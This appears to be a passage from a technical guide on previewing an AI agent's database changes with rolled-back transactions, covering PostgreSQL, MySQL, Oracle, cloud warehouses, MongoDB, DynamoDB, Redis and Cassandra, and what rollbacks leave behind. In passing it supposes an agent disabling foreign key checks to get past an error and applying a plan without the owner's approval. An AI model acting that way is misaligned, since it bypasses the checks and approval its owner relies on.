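If the first two numbers differ, the tool must not send the DELETE. The number returned with the deletion shows whether it ran in the same transaction, and so would reveal a DELETE that ran on connection B. The last number shows whether that transaction is still open. Checking only that some transaction is open isn't enough, because a script may commit and then begin another. SQL Server has a similar function, `CURRENT_TRANSACTION_ID()`.

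If the agent's statement fails, the last reading fails too, as would any other query before the rollback. The tool can instead check the status that the server sends after each message, which many libraries expose. A status of "failed transaction" is normal, and the ROLLBACK will discard everything. "Idle" means that the transaction ended before the error, possibly with a COMMIT.

The warning from a plain ROLLBACK is easy to miss. Psycopg's `rollback()` method doesn't send the command if no transaction is open, so the warning never appears. The example therefore uses ROLLBACK AND CHAIN, which rolls back and immediately opens a new transaction. PostgreSQL's *ROLLBACK* states that this form returns an error if no transaction is open. The final ROLLBACK closes the new, empty transaction.

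The operator should treat that error, or the warning "there is no transaction in progress", as an incident whenever it follows a preview. The same warning elsewhere in the server's log may be harmless. On PostgreSQL's bug list, Herrera (2007) suggested that one user's warnings came from a driver or pooler sending a routine ROLLBACK to clean up its connection.

After a real incident, the tool should block further writes and tell the owner that the deletion may be permanent. It shouldn't return an ordinary error to the agent, because the agent might run the script again. It should also log the transaction number. If the shop keeps backups and PostgreSQL's log of changes, an administrator can restore a second copy of the database to the point just before that transaction and copy the missing orders and items back.

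## Cloud warehouses and NoSQL stores with limited transactions

A rolled-back preview works only if the tool can read the changed data between the write and the commit. Cloud data warehouses, which are hosted databases for analysing large amounts of data, allow this but restrict what a transaction may contain. NoSQL stores keep data as documents or key-value pairs instead of relational tables, and several of them don't let a tool read changed data before it is committed.

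### The shop's orders in a warehouse

Suppose the shop copies its three tables into a warehouse for sales reports, and the owner wants the cancelled orders gone there too. The DELETE again affects 13,200 orders, but this time no order items disappear with them. Snowflake, BigQuery, Amazon Redshift and Databricks accept foreign keys in a table definition but normally don't enforce them, so there is no cascade. (Snowflake's hybrid tables, built for many small writes, do enforce them.) A warehouse preview should therefore look for what the DELETE leaves behind:

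```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
SELECT count(*) FROM order_items i
WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM orders o WHERE o.id = i.order_id);
-- 21120
ROLLBACK;
```

All four warehouses let a session read its own uncommitted changes, so the query finds the 21,120 items without an order. A sales report that adds up items without checking the orders would still include them.

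### Snowflake

In Snowflake, as in MySQL and Oracle, every DDL statement commits the open transaction. This includes statements that only create a new table, so if an agent deletes some orders and then runs `CREATE TABLE order_summary AS SELECT ...` to summarise the rest, the deletion is permanent. According to Snowflake, setting the AUTOCOMMIT parameter also commits the transaction, even if the value doesn't change. But TRUNCATE counts as DML in Snowflake, so a rollback restores the rows.

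When a statement in a transaction fails, Snowflake undoes only that statement and, unlike PostgreSQL, accepts further ones in the same transaction. A tool that ignores errors could therefore show the owner the effect of only part of a script. The tool should stop at the first error or set `TRANSACTION_ABORT_ON_ERROR`.

A stored procedure in Snowflake can't commit its caller's transaction, but it can open and commit its own. If a procedure such as `archive_orders()` commits its changes this way, rolling back the preview doesn't undo them.

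Snowflake's only isolation level for tables is Read Committed, so the tool can't use Repeatable Read to keep other sessions' changes out of its counts.

### BigQuery

A BigQuery transaction normally has to fit into a single query, which may contain many statements. This suits previews because the tool sends everything from BEGIN to ROLLBACK as one text, so the DELETE can't end up on a different connection from the BEGIN. If the text ends without a COMMIT, BigQuery rolls back automatically. However, a COMMIT in the agent's own SQL would still make the deletion permanent.

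A tool that needs to see one result before choosing the next statement can use a session, which links several queries. The transaction then stays open, even after an error, until the tool rolls it back or the session ends.

Google Cloud's *Multi-statement transactions* lists SELECT and the usual DML, including TRUNCATE, as permitted. A transaction can create or drop temporary tables, but not permanent ones. For a preview, rejecting those statements is much safer than implicitly committing the transaction, as Snowflake does. A transaction can change at most 100 tables and make at most 100,000 partition modifications. A partition is a slice of a table, often one day's data, so changing ten years of daily partitions would still be well below the limit.

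### Redshift

Redshift descends from PostgreSQL and can roll back most schema changes. AWS's *Managing concurrent write operations* gives TRUNCATE and VACUUM as exceptions, which commit everything the transaction has done so far. An agent could easily use TRUNCATE to tidy up its working table:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE id IN (SELECT order_id FROM to_delete);
TRUNCATE to_delete;
ROLLBACK;
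SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
-- 46800
```

The agent ran TRUNCATE only on `to_delete`, but the command also committed the deletion of the orders. AWS's documentation page *TRUNCATE* recommends the command as much more efficient than DELETE, so an agent that follows the documentation has a reason to choose it.

Matillion, which makes data pipeline software, replaces TRUNCATE with DELETE FROM when its Redshift components run inside a transaction. A preview tool can do the same, although DELETE is slower. The plan token should then cover the DELETE.

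### Databricks

Databricks released a public preview of transactions across several statements and tables in March 2026. The tables must be managed by its Unity Catalog and have a feature called catalog commits switched on. Microsoft (2026), which offers Databricks on its Azure cloud, announced on 8 May that catalog commits were generally available. The transactions themselves are probably still in preview, since Microsoft's release notes for Databricks SQL up to early November don't list them as generally available.

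Databricks' *Transaction modes* describes two kinds of transaction. A block that starts with BEGIN ATOMIC commits automatically if every statement succeeds, so a tool that wrapped the agent's DELETE in one would delete the orders. To preview the DELETE, the tool would have to use the interactive kind, with BEGIN TRANSACTION before the statement and ROLLBACK after it. Interactive transactions run only on SQL warehouses, the company's servers for SQL queries.

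CREATE, ALTER and DROP must run outside the transaction. So must many metadata queries, including SHOW TABLES, so a general-purpose tool that lists tables during a preview may fail. A transaction can use up to 100 tables.

Databricks takes no locks and checks for conflicts only at commit. A preview therefore doesn't block other writes, but it also can't reveal a conflict that will stop the approved deletion. Databricks also records lineage (which operations read and wrote which tables) and warns that these records persist after a rollback. Someone who later traces the orders table may find a write that never took effect.

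### Time limits

The four warehouses also differ in how long they tolerate an open transaction:

| Warehouse | Schema change in the transaction | TRUNCATE in the transaction | Automatic end of an open transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Commits everything before it | Can be rolled back | After 5 idle minutes if it blocks others, otherwise after 4 hours |
| BigQuery | Refused, except for temporary objects | Can be rolled back | At the end of the query or session |
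| Redshift | Can usually be rolled back | Commits everything before it | After 6 idle hours |
| Databricks | Refused | Not among the supported operations | After 10 idle minutes or 48 hours in total |

Holding the transaction open until the owner decides is therefore unreliable on Snowflake and Databricks. If she takes fifteen minutes to decide, Databricks will already have rolled back the deletion. Snowflake's limits also matter after a crash because, unlike in PostgreSQL, the transaction and its locks can remain after the tool's session disconnects abruptly.

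### Dry runs, clones and time travel

BigQuery's "dry run" option checks a statement without executing it and estimates how many bytes it would process, mainly so that users can predict the cost. It catches a misspelled column or a missing permission, but it isn't a preview in the sense used here. For a DELETE on a table without partitions or clustering, the estimate covers the columns that the statement reads plus the whole table. The estimate would be the same for deleting the cancelled orders, the delivered orders or a single order. The `to_delete` mistake from the introduction would also pass, because the statement is valid.

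A zero-copy clone is much more informative. It is a new table that initially shares the original's stored data, so it is quick to create and only later changes take up extra space. Snowflake, BigQuery and Databricks offer one. The tool can run the agent's statements on the clone, commit them, inspect the result for as long as the owner likes, and then drop the clone. This also works for schema changes, which these three warehouses can't preview in a transaction.

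The agent's statement has to reach the clone, though. In Snowflake, the tool can clone the whole schema so that table names stay the same:

```sql
CREATE SCHEMA shop_preview CLONE shop;
USE SCHEMA shop_preview;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
```

If the agent writes `shop.orders` instead of `orders`, the DELETE goes to the live table, so the tool should run the DELETE under a role that has no rights on the original schema. It should also create the clone before opening any transaction, because CREATE SCHEMA is DDL and would commit a transaction that was already open.

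Time travel lets a user query a table as it was earlier. Snowflake keeps old versions for one day by default and BigQuery for seven. It is useful for undoing a mistake, but the mistake has to happen first, and until someone repairs it every report runs on the wrong data. Restoring the whole table would also remove any orders added since the deletion. Copying back only the missing rows avoids this:

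```sql
INSERT INTO orders
SELECT * FROM orders BEFORE (STATEMENT => '<query id>')
WHERE status = 'cancelled';
```

Databricks has time travel too, but not inside a transaction, so a preview can't compare the uncommitted table with its earlier version. Since February 2026, Databricks has blocked time travel to versions older than the table's retention period for deleted files.

### MongoDB's one-minute transactions

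MongoDB stores documents, which are records that can contain lists and other records. An order and its items usually form a single document, so deleting the order removes its items as well. MongoDB supports transactions over many documents, and the session that makes a change can read it before the commit:

```javascript
const session = db.getMongo().startSession();
const orders = session.getDatabase("shop").orders;
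session.startTransaction();
orders.deleteMany({ status: "cancelled" });
// deletedCount: 13200
orders.countDocuments({});
// 46800
session.abortTransaction();
```

In MongoDB's client libraries, the developer generally has to pass the session to every operation. If the tool omits it from the `deleteMany` call, MongoDB deletes the orders immediately, and aborting the transaction doesn't restore them. The mistake resembles running a DELETE on the wrong connection of a PostgreSQL pool.

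MongoDB does not support transactions on a standalone server, according to its *Production Considerations*, so a developer's simple test installation may not support the preview. Transactions have a default time limit of 60 seconds, according to Packt's *Best practices*, a chapter from a MongoDB textbook. That is enough time for a program to check a deletion but rarely enough for a person to approve one, though the operator can raise the limit with `transactionLifetimeLimitSeconds`.

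A MongoDB transaction can create a collection, the equivalent of a table, but can't drop one, so the tool has to test a drop on a copy. According to a Chinese translation of the version 4.4 manual, made by the MongoDB user community Mongoing, the audit log includes the operations of an aborted transaction but no entry for the abort. An investigator could mistake a previewed deletion for a real one.

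### DynamoDB, Redis and Cassandra

DynamoDB, Amazon's key-value and document store, can apply a group of writes with one call, `TransactWriteItems`, so that either all of them take effect or none do. The tool sends the whole group and gets back a success or the reasons for a failure, so it never has uncommitted data to inspect. The call accepts at most 100 items and 4 megabytes, so deleting the shop's 13,200 cancelled orders takes 132 calls. If the eightieth fails, the 7,900 orders from the earlier calls are already deleted.

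Redis is a key-value store that keeps its data in memory. Its MULTI command starts a queue, and EXEC runs the queued commands without letting other clients' commands in between:

```text
MULTI
SET order:17:status archived     # QUEUED
INCR order:17:status             # QUEUED
EXEC                             # OK, then an error
GET order:17:status              # "archived"
```

INCR fails because it can only add one to a number, and "archived" is text. The SET before it still takes effect, since Redis has no rollback. DISCARD can't undo the SET because it only empties the queue before any commands have run. To preview changes to a few keys, the tool can copy them to temporary names with COPY, run the changes on the copies and read the result.

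Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many servers, has long offered conditional writes within one partition, a group of rows stored together. Version 6.0 adds general transactions across partitions and tables. The Apache Software Foundation's release catalogue dates *Apache Cassandra 6.0-alpha1* to 21 March 2026, and the developers intended that release only for development and testing. In the programme for an October conference, Apache Cassandra (2026) still describes storage work as "landing in 6.0", which suggests that the final version wasn't yet out.

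The new transactions won't allow a rolled-back preview anyway. According to *Adopting ACID Transactions*, an unofficial draft guide, a transaction has to fit into a single block of statements that runs from BEGIN TRANSACTION to COMMIT TRANSACTION. Unlike a BigQuery script, the block can't write data, query the result and then roll back.

### Computing the preview by reading

If a store can't roll back writes, the tool can preview a change without making it. It reads the matching documents, calculates what each would look like after the change, and saves the old and new versions as a plan. After approval, it writes the new versions.

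OMGDB, a document database with an MCP server for agents, has this design built in. Suppose the shop keeps its orders there and the agent wants to mark the cancelled ones as archived:

```bash
omgdb plan-update shop.omgdb orders \
  '{"status":"cancelled"}' '{"$set":{"archived":true}}'
# {"token":"...","matched":13200,"sampleBeforeAfter":[...]}
omgdb apply shop.omgdb <token>
```

The first command writes nothing to the database. According to OMGDB's *Agent-Safe Mutations*, it saves the old and new contents of every matching document in a file and returns a token, the number of matches and up to three examples. Three examples out of 13,200 are a poor sample, but a program can search the file for unusual orders without running the change again. The second command replaces all the recorded documents in one transaction.

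The plan lists individual documents, so applying it doesn't affect an order that a customer cancels after the preview, whereas rerunning a DELETE or UPDATE with the condition `status = 'cancelled'` would. But the plan can overwrite newer data. If an employee reopens order 17 after the preview, `apply` restores the old, cancelled version with `archived` added. The documentation describes no check against this, although the file contains the old versions that such a check would need.

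OMGDB's `rollback` command has the same weakness. It writes the old documents back after the change has become permanent, so any later changes to those documents are lost. The three MCP tools also require the same read-write permission, so an agent that can make a plan can apply it without approval.

On DynamoDB, the tool would have to build the plan itself. It would record the keys of the cancelled orders, get approval, and delete them in groups of 100. Each deletion can carry a condition, so DynamoDB refuses a group if one of its orders is no longer cancelled:

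```json
{
  "Delete": {
    "TableName": "orders",
    "Key": { "id": { "N": "17" } },
    "ConditionExpression": "#s = :cancelled",
    "ExpressionAttributeNames": { "#s": "status" },
    "ExpressionAttributeValues": {
      ":cancelled": { "S": "cancelled" }
    }
  }
}
```

A plan computed by reading contains only what the tool calculates. The real write may break a validation rule or a unique key that the tool didn't check. It may also cause code to run on the server. If the shop has a function that returns the goods to stock whenever an order is deleted, the plan lists the 13,200 deletions but not the change to the stock. A rolled-back transaction in PostgreSQL would run such a function as an ordinary trigger and show the new stock figures. The tool may also calculate an update differently from the database, for example when it rounds a price. OMGDB reduces that risk because the database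 computes the new documents.

The systems fall into three groups according to how much a rolled-back transaction can preview:

| Rolled-back preview | System | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful for rows and most schema changes | Redshift | Refuse TRUNCATE and VACUUM |
| Row changes only | Snowflake | Refuse DDL before opening the transaction and test it on a clone |
| Row changes only | BigQuery | Send the preview as one query and test schema changes on a clone |
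| Row changes only | Databricks | Use the interactive form and test schema changes on a clone |
| Row changes only | MongoDB | Pass the session to every operation and finish within the time limit |
| Not possible | DynamoDB | Compute a plan by reading and apply it with conditions |
| Not possible | Redis | Try the commands on copied keys |
| Not possible | Cassandra | Compute a plan by reading and apply it with conditions |

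## Counters, tables and session state that a rollback does not restore

In PostgreSQL, a rollback restores all 13,200 orders that a preview deleted. It also removes any rows that the preview inserted, but it doesn't return their identifiers to the sequence, the counter that supplies numbers for new rows. MySQL and SQL Server have some kinds of table whose changes a rollback doesn't undo, and a connection can keep locks and settings from a preview long after the preview ends.

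### Why a rollback doesn't return numbers

Suppose the shop's newest order is number 60,000 and two customers place orders at the same moment. The first customer's transaction takes 60,001 and is still open when the second one needs a number. If a rollback could return 60,001, the second order's number would depend on whether the first transaction committed, so the second customer would have to wait for it to end. PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* gives avoiding this wait as the reason for not reusing the number. The second order gets 60,002 at once, and if the first transaction rolls back, 60,001 remains a gap.

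Mallery (2004), in *Bug #6714 INNoDB transaction rollback does not reset auto increment fields*, asked MySQL's developers to close such gaps in auto-increment numbers, and they declined. One developer said that another transaction may already have committed a row with the next number before the first one rolls back. Another, Heikki Tuuri, said that users could build a transactional counter themselves, but each transaction would have to lock it until the commit. If a preview held that lock while the owner read it, nobody else could place an order.

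### The identifier in the preview is not the final one

Suppose the shop adds a table of reasons for cancelling, which has two rows so far, and the agent wants to add two more:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO reasons (name)
VALUES ('arrived late'), ('wrong size')
RETURNING id, name;
-- 3 | arrived late
-- 4 | wrong size
ROLLBACK;

-- after approval, the same INSERT again, now committed:
-- 5 | arrived late
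-- 6 | wrong size
```

The owner approved rows 3 and 4, and the table now contains 1, 2, 5 and 6. The *sw-postgres-mcp* documentation uses the same numbers in its example and calls a previewed identifier "illustrative, not a promise".

The new numbers do no harm unless someone has already used the old ones. An agent that saw "arrived late" with the number 3 may well write `UPDATE orders SET reason_id = 3` next. If `reason_id` has a foreign key, PostgreSQL returns an error. Without one, the orders point to a reason that doesn't exist. Guessing the next number is worse. If an employee adds "ordered twice" between the preview and the replay, that row gets number 5, and an agent that guessed 5 assigns the wrong reason to orders without any error.

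An identifier from a preview should therefore never appear in a later statement. Once the INSERT is permanent, the agent can look the row up by name:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET reason_id = (SELECT id FROM reasons
                 WHERE name = 'arrived late')
WHERE id IN (17, 204);
```

This doesn't work in *sw-postgres-mcp* because its update tool sends every new value as a parameter, so a value can't be a subquery. The agent has to execute the insert and read the new identifier with the query tool before it can preview the update.

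The server checks a replayed DELETE against its preview but doesn't check a replayed INSERT, because generated identifiers change between the preview and the replay. The rows would never match, so the check would refuse every insert into a table with such identifiers. A tool could instead compare only the columns that the agent filled in.

An INSERT with an ON CONFLICT clause uses a sequence number for each row before PostgreSQL checks whether the row already exists. If 500 rows all overwrite existing ones, the preview and the replay together use 1,000 numbers and add no rows. A DELETE uses no numbers itself, but if a trigger writes each deleted order to a numbered log table, every preview of the shop's deletion uses 13,200 of that table's numbers.

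### MySQL, SQL Server and Oracle

The other large databases don't return numbers either. They differ mainly in what happens when the server stops:

| System | Numbers from a rolled-back insert | Effect of a restart or crash |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Not reused | After a crash, a number from an uncommitted transaction may come up again |
| MySQL 5.7, AUTO_INCREMENT | Not reused while the server runs | Any restart sets the counter back to the highest number in the table |
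| MySQL 8.0 and later, AUTO_INCREMENT | Not reused | A normal restart changes nothing, but a crash may cause reuse |
| SQL Server, IDENTITY | Not reused | The server may skip numbers it had reserved in memory |
| Oracle, sequence | Not reused | A crash skips up to 20 numbers by default |

MySQL 5.7 kept the counter only in memory. After a restart, it continued from the highest identifier in the table, according to the MySQL 8.0 manual. Zaitsev (2003) reported the problem in *Bug #199 Innodb autoincrement stats los on restart*, which was last updated 14 years later. If the shop's database restarted after the preview, the next reason would get number 3 after all. If an employee added that reason, the number 3 that the agent had copied would belong to the employee's row.

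MySQL 8.0 writes the auto-increment counter to disk whenever it changes. *AUTO_INCREMENT Handling in InnoDB* notes that the server may still issue the same number again if it crashes before the latest change reaches the disk. PostgreSQL can also reissue a number after a crash, so its manual advises against using a number outside the database before the transaction commits. Printing an order number from a preview on a parcel label goes against this advice.

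In Oracle, several tables can share one sequence, so previewing an insert into one table can leave gaps in another table's numbering, according to Oracle's *CREATE SEQUENCE*. SQL Server users can limit gaps by using a sequence that does not reserve numbers in advance instead of an IDENTITY column. According to Microsoft's *CREATE TABLE (Transact-SQL) IDENTITY (Property)*, only transactions that never commit then leave gaps, so previews can still leave them.

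### Resetting a counter

PostgreSQL has several ways to reset a sequence, and a rollback undoes only some of them:

| Operation in the preview | Sequence after ROLLBACK |
|---|---|
| INSERT that takes numbers | Stays advanced |
| `setval()` | Keeps the new value |
| `ALTER SEQUENCE ... RESTART` | Returns to the old value (since version 10) |
| `TRUNCATE ... RESTART IDENTITY` | Returns to the old value |
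| `CREATE SEQUENCE` | No longer exists |

The function `setval()` is the dangerous one. Suppose the shop's last three orders, 59,998 to 60,000, are among the cancelled ones, and the agent tidies up the counter after deleting them:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
SELECT setval('orders_id_seq', (SELECT max(id) FROM orders));
-- 59997
ROLLBACK;
```

The rollback restores the three orders, but the counter stays at 59,997. The next three customers' orders get the numbers 59,998 to 60,000, which the restored orders already use, and fail with duplicate key errors. Each failure uses up a number, so the fourth order succeeds and the fault disappears before anyone has found it.

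Permissions can block `setval()` during a preview. PostgreSQL requires the UPDATE right on a sequence to call it, while the USAGE right is enough to take the next number, so the preview's role should have USAGE at most. A parser that accepts only SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE doesn't block `setval()`, because the function runs inside a SELECT.

`TRUNCATE ... RESTART IDENTITY`, which empties a table and restarts its numbering, used to have the same problem as `setval()`. Lane describes the fix in *Make TRUNCATE ... RESTART IDENTITY restart sequences transactionally*. PostgreSQL now creates a new storage file for the sequence and goes back to the old file if the transaction doesn't commit. The rollback also undoes any numbering the preview uses after the restart, because those numbers come from the new file.

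According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER SEQUENCE*, a transaction that resets the counter with this command can be rolled back safely, but other sessions can't take numbers from the sequence until the transaction ends. So nobody can place an order during the preview.

The documentation of *sw-postgres-mcp* warns that previewing a CREATE TABLE with an identity column also permanently uses up sequence numbers. This seems wrong, at least for a new table, because the rollback removes both the table and its sequence.

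### Running out of numbers

A 32-bit integer column can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647. Suppose the shop keeps its suppliers' prices in a table whose key is such a column, and an agent repeatedly previews an import of a million rows. After 2,147 previews, the sequence has only 483,647 numbers left, even if the table is still empty because nobody approved an import. The next preview uses those up and fails, and so does every later INSERT that needs a number from the sequence, even for a single row.

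At one preview a day, the sequence runs out in almost six years. An agent that retries a failing import every ten minutes uses it up in about 15 days. If the owner approves every import, each preview and import together take two million numbers, so the sequence lasts for 1,073 imports. A row limit doesn't help if the tool checks it against the preview's result, as *sw-postgres-mcp* does, because the refused statement has already used its numbers.

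Smaller key types run out much sooner. PostgreSQL's `smallint` ends at 32,767, so 65 previews of a 500-row insert nearly exhaust it. The shop's tables use `bigint`, which goes up to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE SEQUENCE* documentation, enough for about nine trillion previews of a million rows each.

The error message may not help. When an AUTO_INCREMENT column is full, MySQL reports a duplicate key, and an agent could respond by looking for a duplicate row to delete. It is better to check the remaining range before a large preview:

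```sql
SELECT last_value, max_value FROM pg_sequences
WHERE sequencename = 'prices_id_seq';
```

If the range is short, the tool can preview the import on a copy. Changing the column to `bigint` solves the problem permanently, but PostgreSQL has to rewrite the whole table and blocks all access to it until it finishes.

### When a gap matters

For most tables a gap is harmless, because an identifier only has to be unique. Deleting the cancelled orders leaves 13,200 gaps anyway. Gaps cause problems when people or programs assume that a missing number means something. A commenter on Mallery's report had a message queue where a skipped number would confuse the receivers.

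Invoice numbers are the most common serious case. Tax rules in many countries require them to run in order, and an auditor may ask what happened to a missing invoice. The usual solution is a table with a single row that holds the last number:

```sql
UPDATE invoice_counter
SET last_number = last_number + 1
RETURNING last_number;
-- 1042
```

An invoice counter stored in a table is an ordinary row, so a rollback restores it and leaves no gap in the numbering. But the preview locks the row, and nobody else can write an invoice until the rollback. The next invoice, for another customer, then gets the preview's number, 1042. Copying that number into a later statement is therefore riskier than copying one from a sequence, which would not be reused.

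### Tables without transactions

MySQL lets each table use a different storage engine, the component that reads and writes the data. InnoDB supports transactions. MyISAM, the default until version 5.5, doesn't, and neither does MEMORY, which keeps its rows in the server's working memory. If the shop's orders were in a MyISAM table, the preview would delete them for good:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
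-- Query OK, 13200 rows affected
ROLLBACK;
-- Query OK, 0 rows affected, 1 warning
SHOW WARNINGS;
-- 1196: Some non-transactional changed tables
--       couldn't be rolled back
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
-- 46800
```

MyISAM ignores foreign keys too, so the 21,120 order items would remain without their orders.

When a rollback can't undo changes to a nontransactional table, such as one that uses MyISAM, MySQL reports success with warning 1196. Many client libraries don't show warnings unless the program asks for them. In MySQL's *Bug #89334 Insert not rollbacked in transaction*, a Java developer reported that a rollback had failed to remove an inserted row. The reply explained that his tables used MyISAM and that the server had issued the warning. A preview tool should run SHOW WARNINGS after every rollback and treat warning 1196 as an incident, although it comes too late to prevent the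 change.

Old databases often still contain MyISAM tables. Some came about by accident: if the requested engine isn't available, MySQL may create a MyISAM table instead, although the default settings of current versions return an error. The tool should therefore check the engines before it opens the transaction:

```sql
SELECT table_name, engine
FROM information_schema.tables
WHERE table_schema = 'shop' AND engine <> 'InnoDB';
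```

The query covers the whole schema because a trigger on an InnoDB table may write to a MyISAM table, such as a deletion log. A rollback would then restore the orders but leave 13,200 false entries in the log. PostgreSQL's own tables all roll back, even "unlogged" tables, which may lose their contents in a crash.

SQL Server's table variables also keep their rows after a rollback. They rarely cause damage because they disappear at the end of the batch, the group of statements that the client sent together. But if a script collects the cancelled orders in a table variable, rolls back and collects them again in the same batch, the variable contains each order twice, for 26,400 rows in all, and a total calculated from it would be doubled.

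### What stays on the connection

A connection that goes back to a pool can pass on more than a changed timeout. In PostgreSQL, it may still hold an advisory lock, a lock on a number whose meaning the application's developers have agreed on. Suppose the shop's nightly archiving job takes advisory lock 42 so that it never runs twice at once, and the agent copies that line into its script:

```sql
BEGIN;
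SELECT pg_advisory_lock(42);
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
ROLLBACK;
```

Suppose an agent previews an update to some orders in PostgreSQL and calls `pg_advisory_lock(42)`, taking a lock that a nightly job also needs. The rollback releases the locks on the orders but not the advisory lock, which belongs to the session, so the job waits until someone closes the connection. A lock taken with `pg_advisory_xact_lock(42)` would have ended with the transaction. Locks taken with MySQL's `GET_LOCK()` also survive a rollback.

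Prepared statements, which the server stores under a name for repeated use, also survive a rollback. If one preview prepares a statement called `purge` and the next preview on the same connection tries to prepare another with that name, PostgreSQL returns an error. A tool that ignores the error and executes `purge` runs the first preview's SQL.

In PostgreSQL, a rollback undoes a SET command run inside the preview transaction, but not one run before BEGIN. In MySQL, it undoes neither. An agent using MySQL might run `SET foreign_key_checks = 0` to get past an error during a preview. If the approved deletion of the orders later runs on that connection, it doesn't cascade and all 21,120 items remain, although an earlier preview had correctly shown them as deleted.

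The session also remembers the last number it took from a sequence. After a rollback, the function `currval()` still returns the number from the cancelled transaction, according to PostgreSQL. A program that uses `currval()` to link new items to "the order just created" would then use the number of an order that doesn't exist.

Closing the connection after each preview clears all of this. If that is too slow, the tool can send PostgreSQL's `DISCARD ALL`, which releases advisory locks, deletes prepared statements and temporary tables, resets the settings and clears the session's record of the last sequence numbers. It must come after the ROLLBACK because it can't run inside a transaction. PgBouncer sends the command automatically in session pooling, but not by default in transaction pooling, so in that mode session state left by a preview can reach the shop's own website.

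## Writes that travel over a second connection

Closing the connection clears the session state a preview left behind, but it can't undo a change that another connection has committed. A rollback undoes only the changes made in its own transaction. If a trigger on the shop's orders opens a second transaction, writes a log entry and commits, the entry stays in the log after the tool rolls back the deletion.

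### Oracle's autonomous transactions

Oracle has a built-in feature for this, the autonomous transaction, which commits or rolls back independently of the transaction that started it. A developer requests one with a pragma, an instruction to the compiler. Oracle's *AUTONOMOUS_TRANSACTION Pragma* allows it in procedures, functions and most triggers. Suppose the shop runs on Oracle and logs every deleted order this way:

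```sql
CREATE OR REPLACE TRIGGER log_deletion
  BEFORE DELETE ON orders FOR EACH ROW
DECLARE
  PRAGMA AUTONOMOUS_TRANSACTION;
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO deletion_log (order_id, deleted_at)
  VALUES (:old.id, SYSDATE);
  COMMIT;
END;
/
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
-- 13200 rows deleted.
ROLLBACK;
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;         -- 60000
SELECT count(*) FROM deletion_log;   -- 13200
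```

For each order, Oracle suspends the main transaction, runs the trigger in a transaction of its own and then continues with the deletion. After the preview, the log lists 13,200 deletions that never happened. If the owner approves and the tool replays the DELETE, the log has 26,400 entries for 13,200 deleted orders.

Other sessions can read each log entry as soon as the trigger commits it. If a program uses the log to remove deleted orders from the shop's warehouse, it may do so while the owner is still reading the preview.

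Oracle's *Autonomous Transactions* demonstrates the same effect with salaries. Someone raises an employee's salary from 2,900 to 3,045 and rolls the change back, but the log still shows the raise. Logging code uses autonomous transactions so that its entries survive a rollback. Otherwise, when an error makes a program roll back, the log entry about the error disappears too. A security log may also need to record that an employee deleted some orders, looked at the result and rolled back. The shop's log is misleading only because it records an attempted deletion as a completed one.

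The pragma also changes what a COMMIT inside a procedure does. Morgan's Library's *Oracle Pragma Autonomous Transaction* demonstrates this with a procedure that inserts a row, calls a second procedure, and then rolls back. The second procedure inserts another row and commits. Without the pragma, that COMMIT makes both rows permanent, but with it, only the second procedure's row survives the rollback.

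Autonomous triggers can do more than write logs. Oracle lets a trigger run DDL only if the trigger is autonomous, and its manual includes an example that drops a table whenever someone inserts a row into a log. A preview of that INSERT would drop the table permanently. Even a SELECT can write if it calls an autonomous function.

A tool that counts log entries during the preview may miss the new ones. The new entries are visible to the main transaction under Read Committed, Oracle's default, but not under Serializable, which a tool might choose to get stable counts. Counting again in a new transaction after the rollback works under both isolation levels and shows which entries have become permanent.

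### dblink and background workers in PostgreSQL

Standard PostgreSQL has no autonomous transactions. (EDB sells a server based on PostgreSQL that does, and EDB's *PRAGMA AUTONOMOUS_TRANSACTION* lists triggers among the places where developers can use the pragma.) Developers imitate them with dblink, an extension supplied with PostgreSQL that runs SQL over a new connection. The connection can lead back to the same database:

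```sql
CREATE FUNCTION log_deletion() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  PERFORM dblink_exec('shop_log', format(
    'INSERT INTO deletion_log (order_id) VALUES (%s)', OLD.id));
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER log_deletion AFTER DELETE ON orders
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION log_deletion();
```

Here `shop_log` is a stored server definition that points to the shop's own database. A preview of the deletion then runs as follows:

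| Step | Preview's connection | Second connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BEGIN | |
| 2 | DELETE removes and locks 13,200 orders | |
| 3 | The trigger for the first order calls dblink and waits | |
| 4 | | INSERT adds a log entry and commits at once |
| 5 | The triggers for the other orders do the same | 13,199 more inserts and commits |
| 6 | ROLLBACK restores the orders | The log keeps 13,200 entries |

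Per-transaction statistics are otherwise the best check for unexpected effects, but they don't show log entries written over a second connection, because those writes belong to a different session. Under Repeatable Read, a count of the log inside the preview doesn't include these entries either.

A failed preview can also leave false entries in the log. This function opens a new connection for every order. If each call takes 5 milliseconds, the deletion would take 66 seconds, but *sw-postgres-mcp* has a 10-second limit. PostgreSQL would cancel the statement after about 2,000 orders, leaving the agent with an error and the log with a false entry for each of those orders. If the agent tried again, it would add about 2,000 more.

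The pg_background extension has the same effect without a connection string. It passes SQL to a background worker, a separate server process that runs the SQL in its own transaction.

If the shop needs to log attempts, it can keep the second connection and store the transaction number from `pg_current_xact_id()` with each entry. PostgreSQL's `pg_xact_status()` later returns "aborted" for a preview and "committed" for a real deletion. It works only for fairly recent transactions, so a nightly job should copy that status into the log. If the shop wants to log only real deletions, an ordinary INSERT in the trigger is simpler, and a rollback undoes it.

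Some functions also contain the second connection's password in their source code. PostgreSQL lets every role read function source code by default, so an agent with a read-only role could find the password and connect without the preview tool. A server definition like `shop_log` avoids this because PostgreSQL stores the password separately and hides it from ordinary roles.

### When the second connection waits for the preview

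The second connection is an ordinary session, so the preview's locks can block it. Suppose the trigger function also tries to mark the order as removed:

```sql
PERFORM dblink_exec('shop_log', format(
  'UPDATE orders SET status = ''removed'' WHERE id = %s', OLD.id));
```

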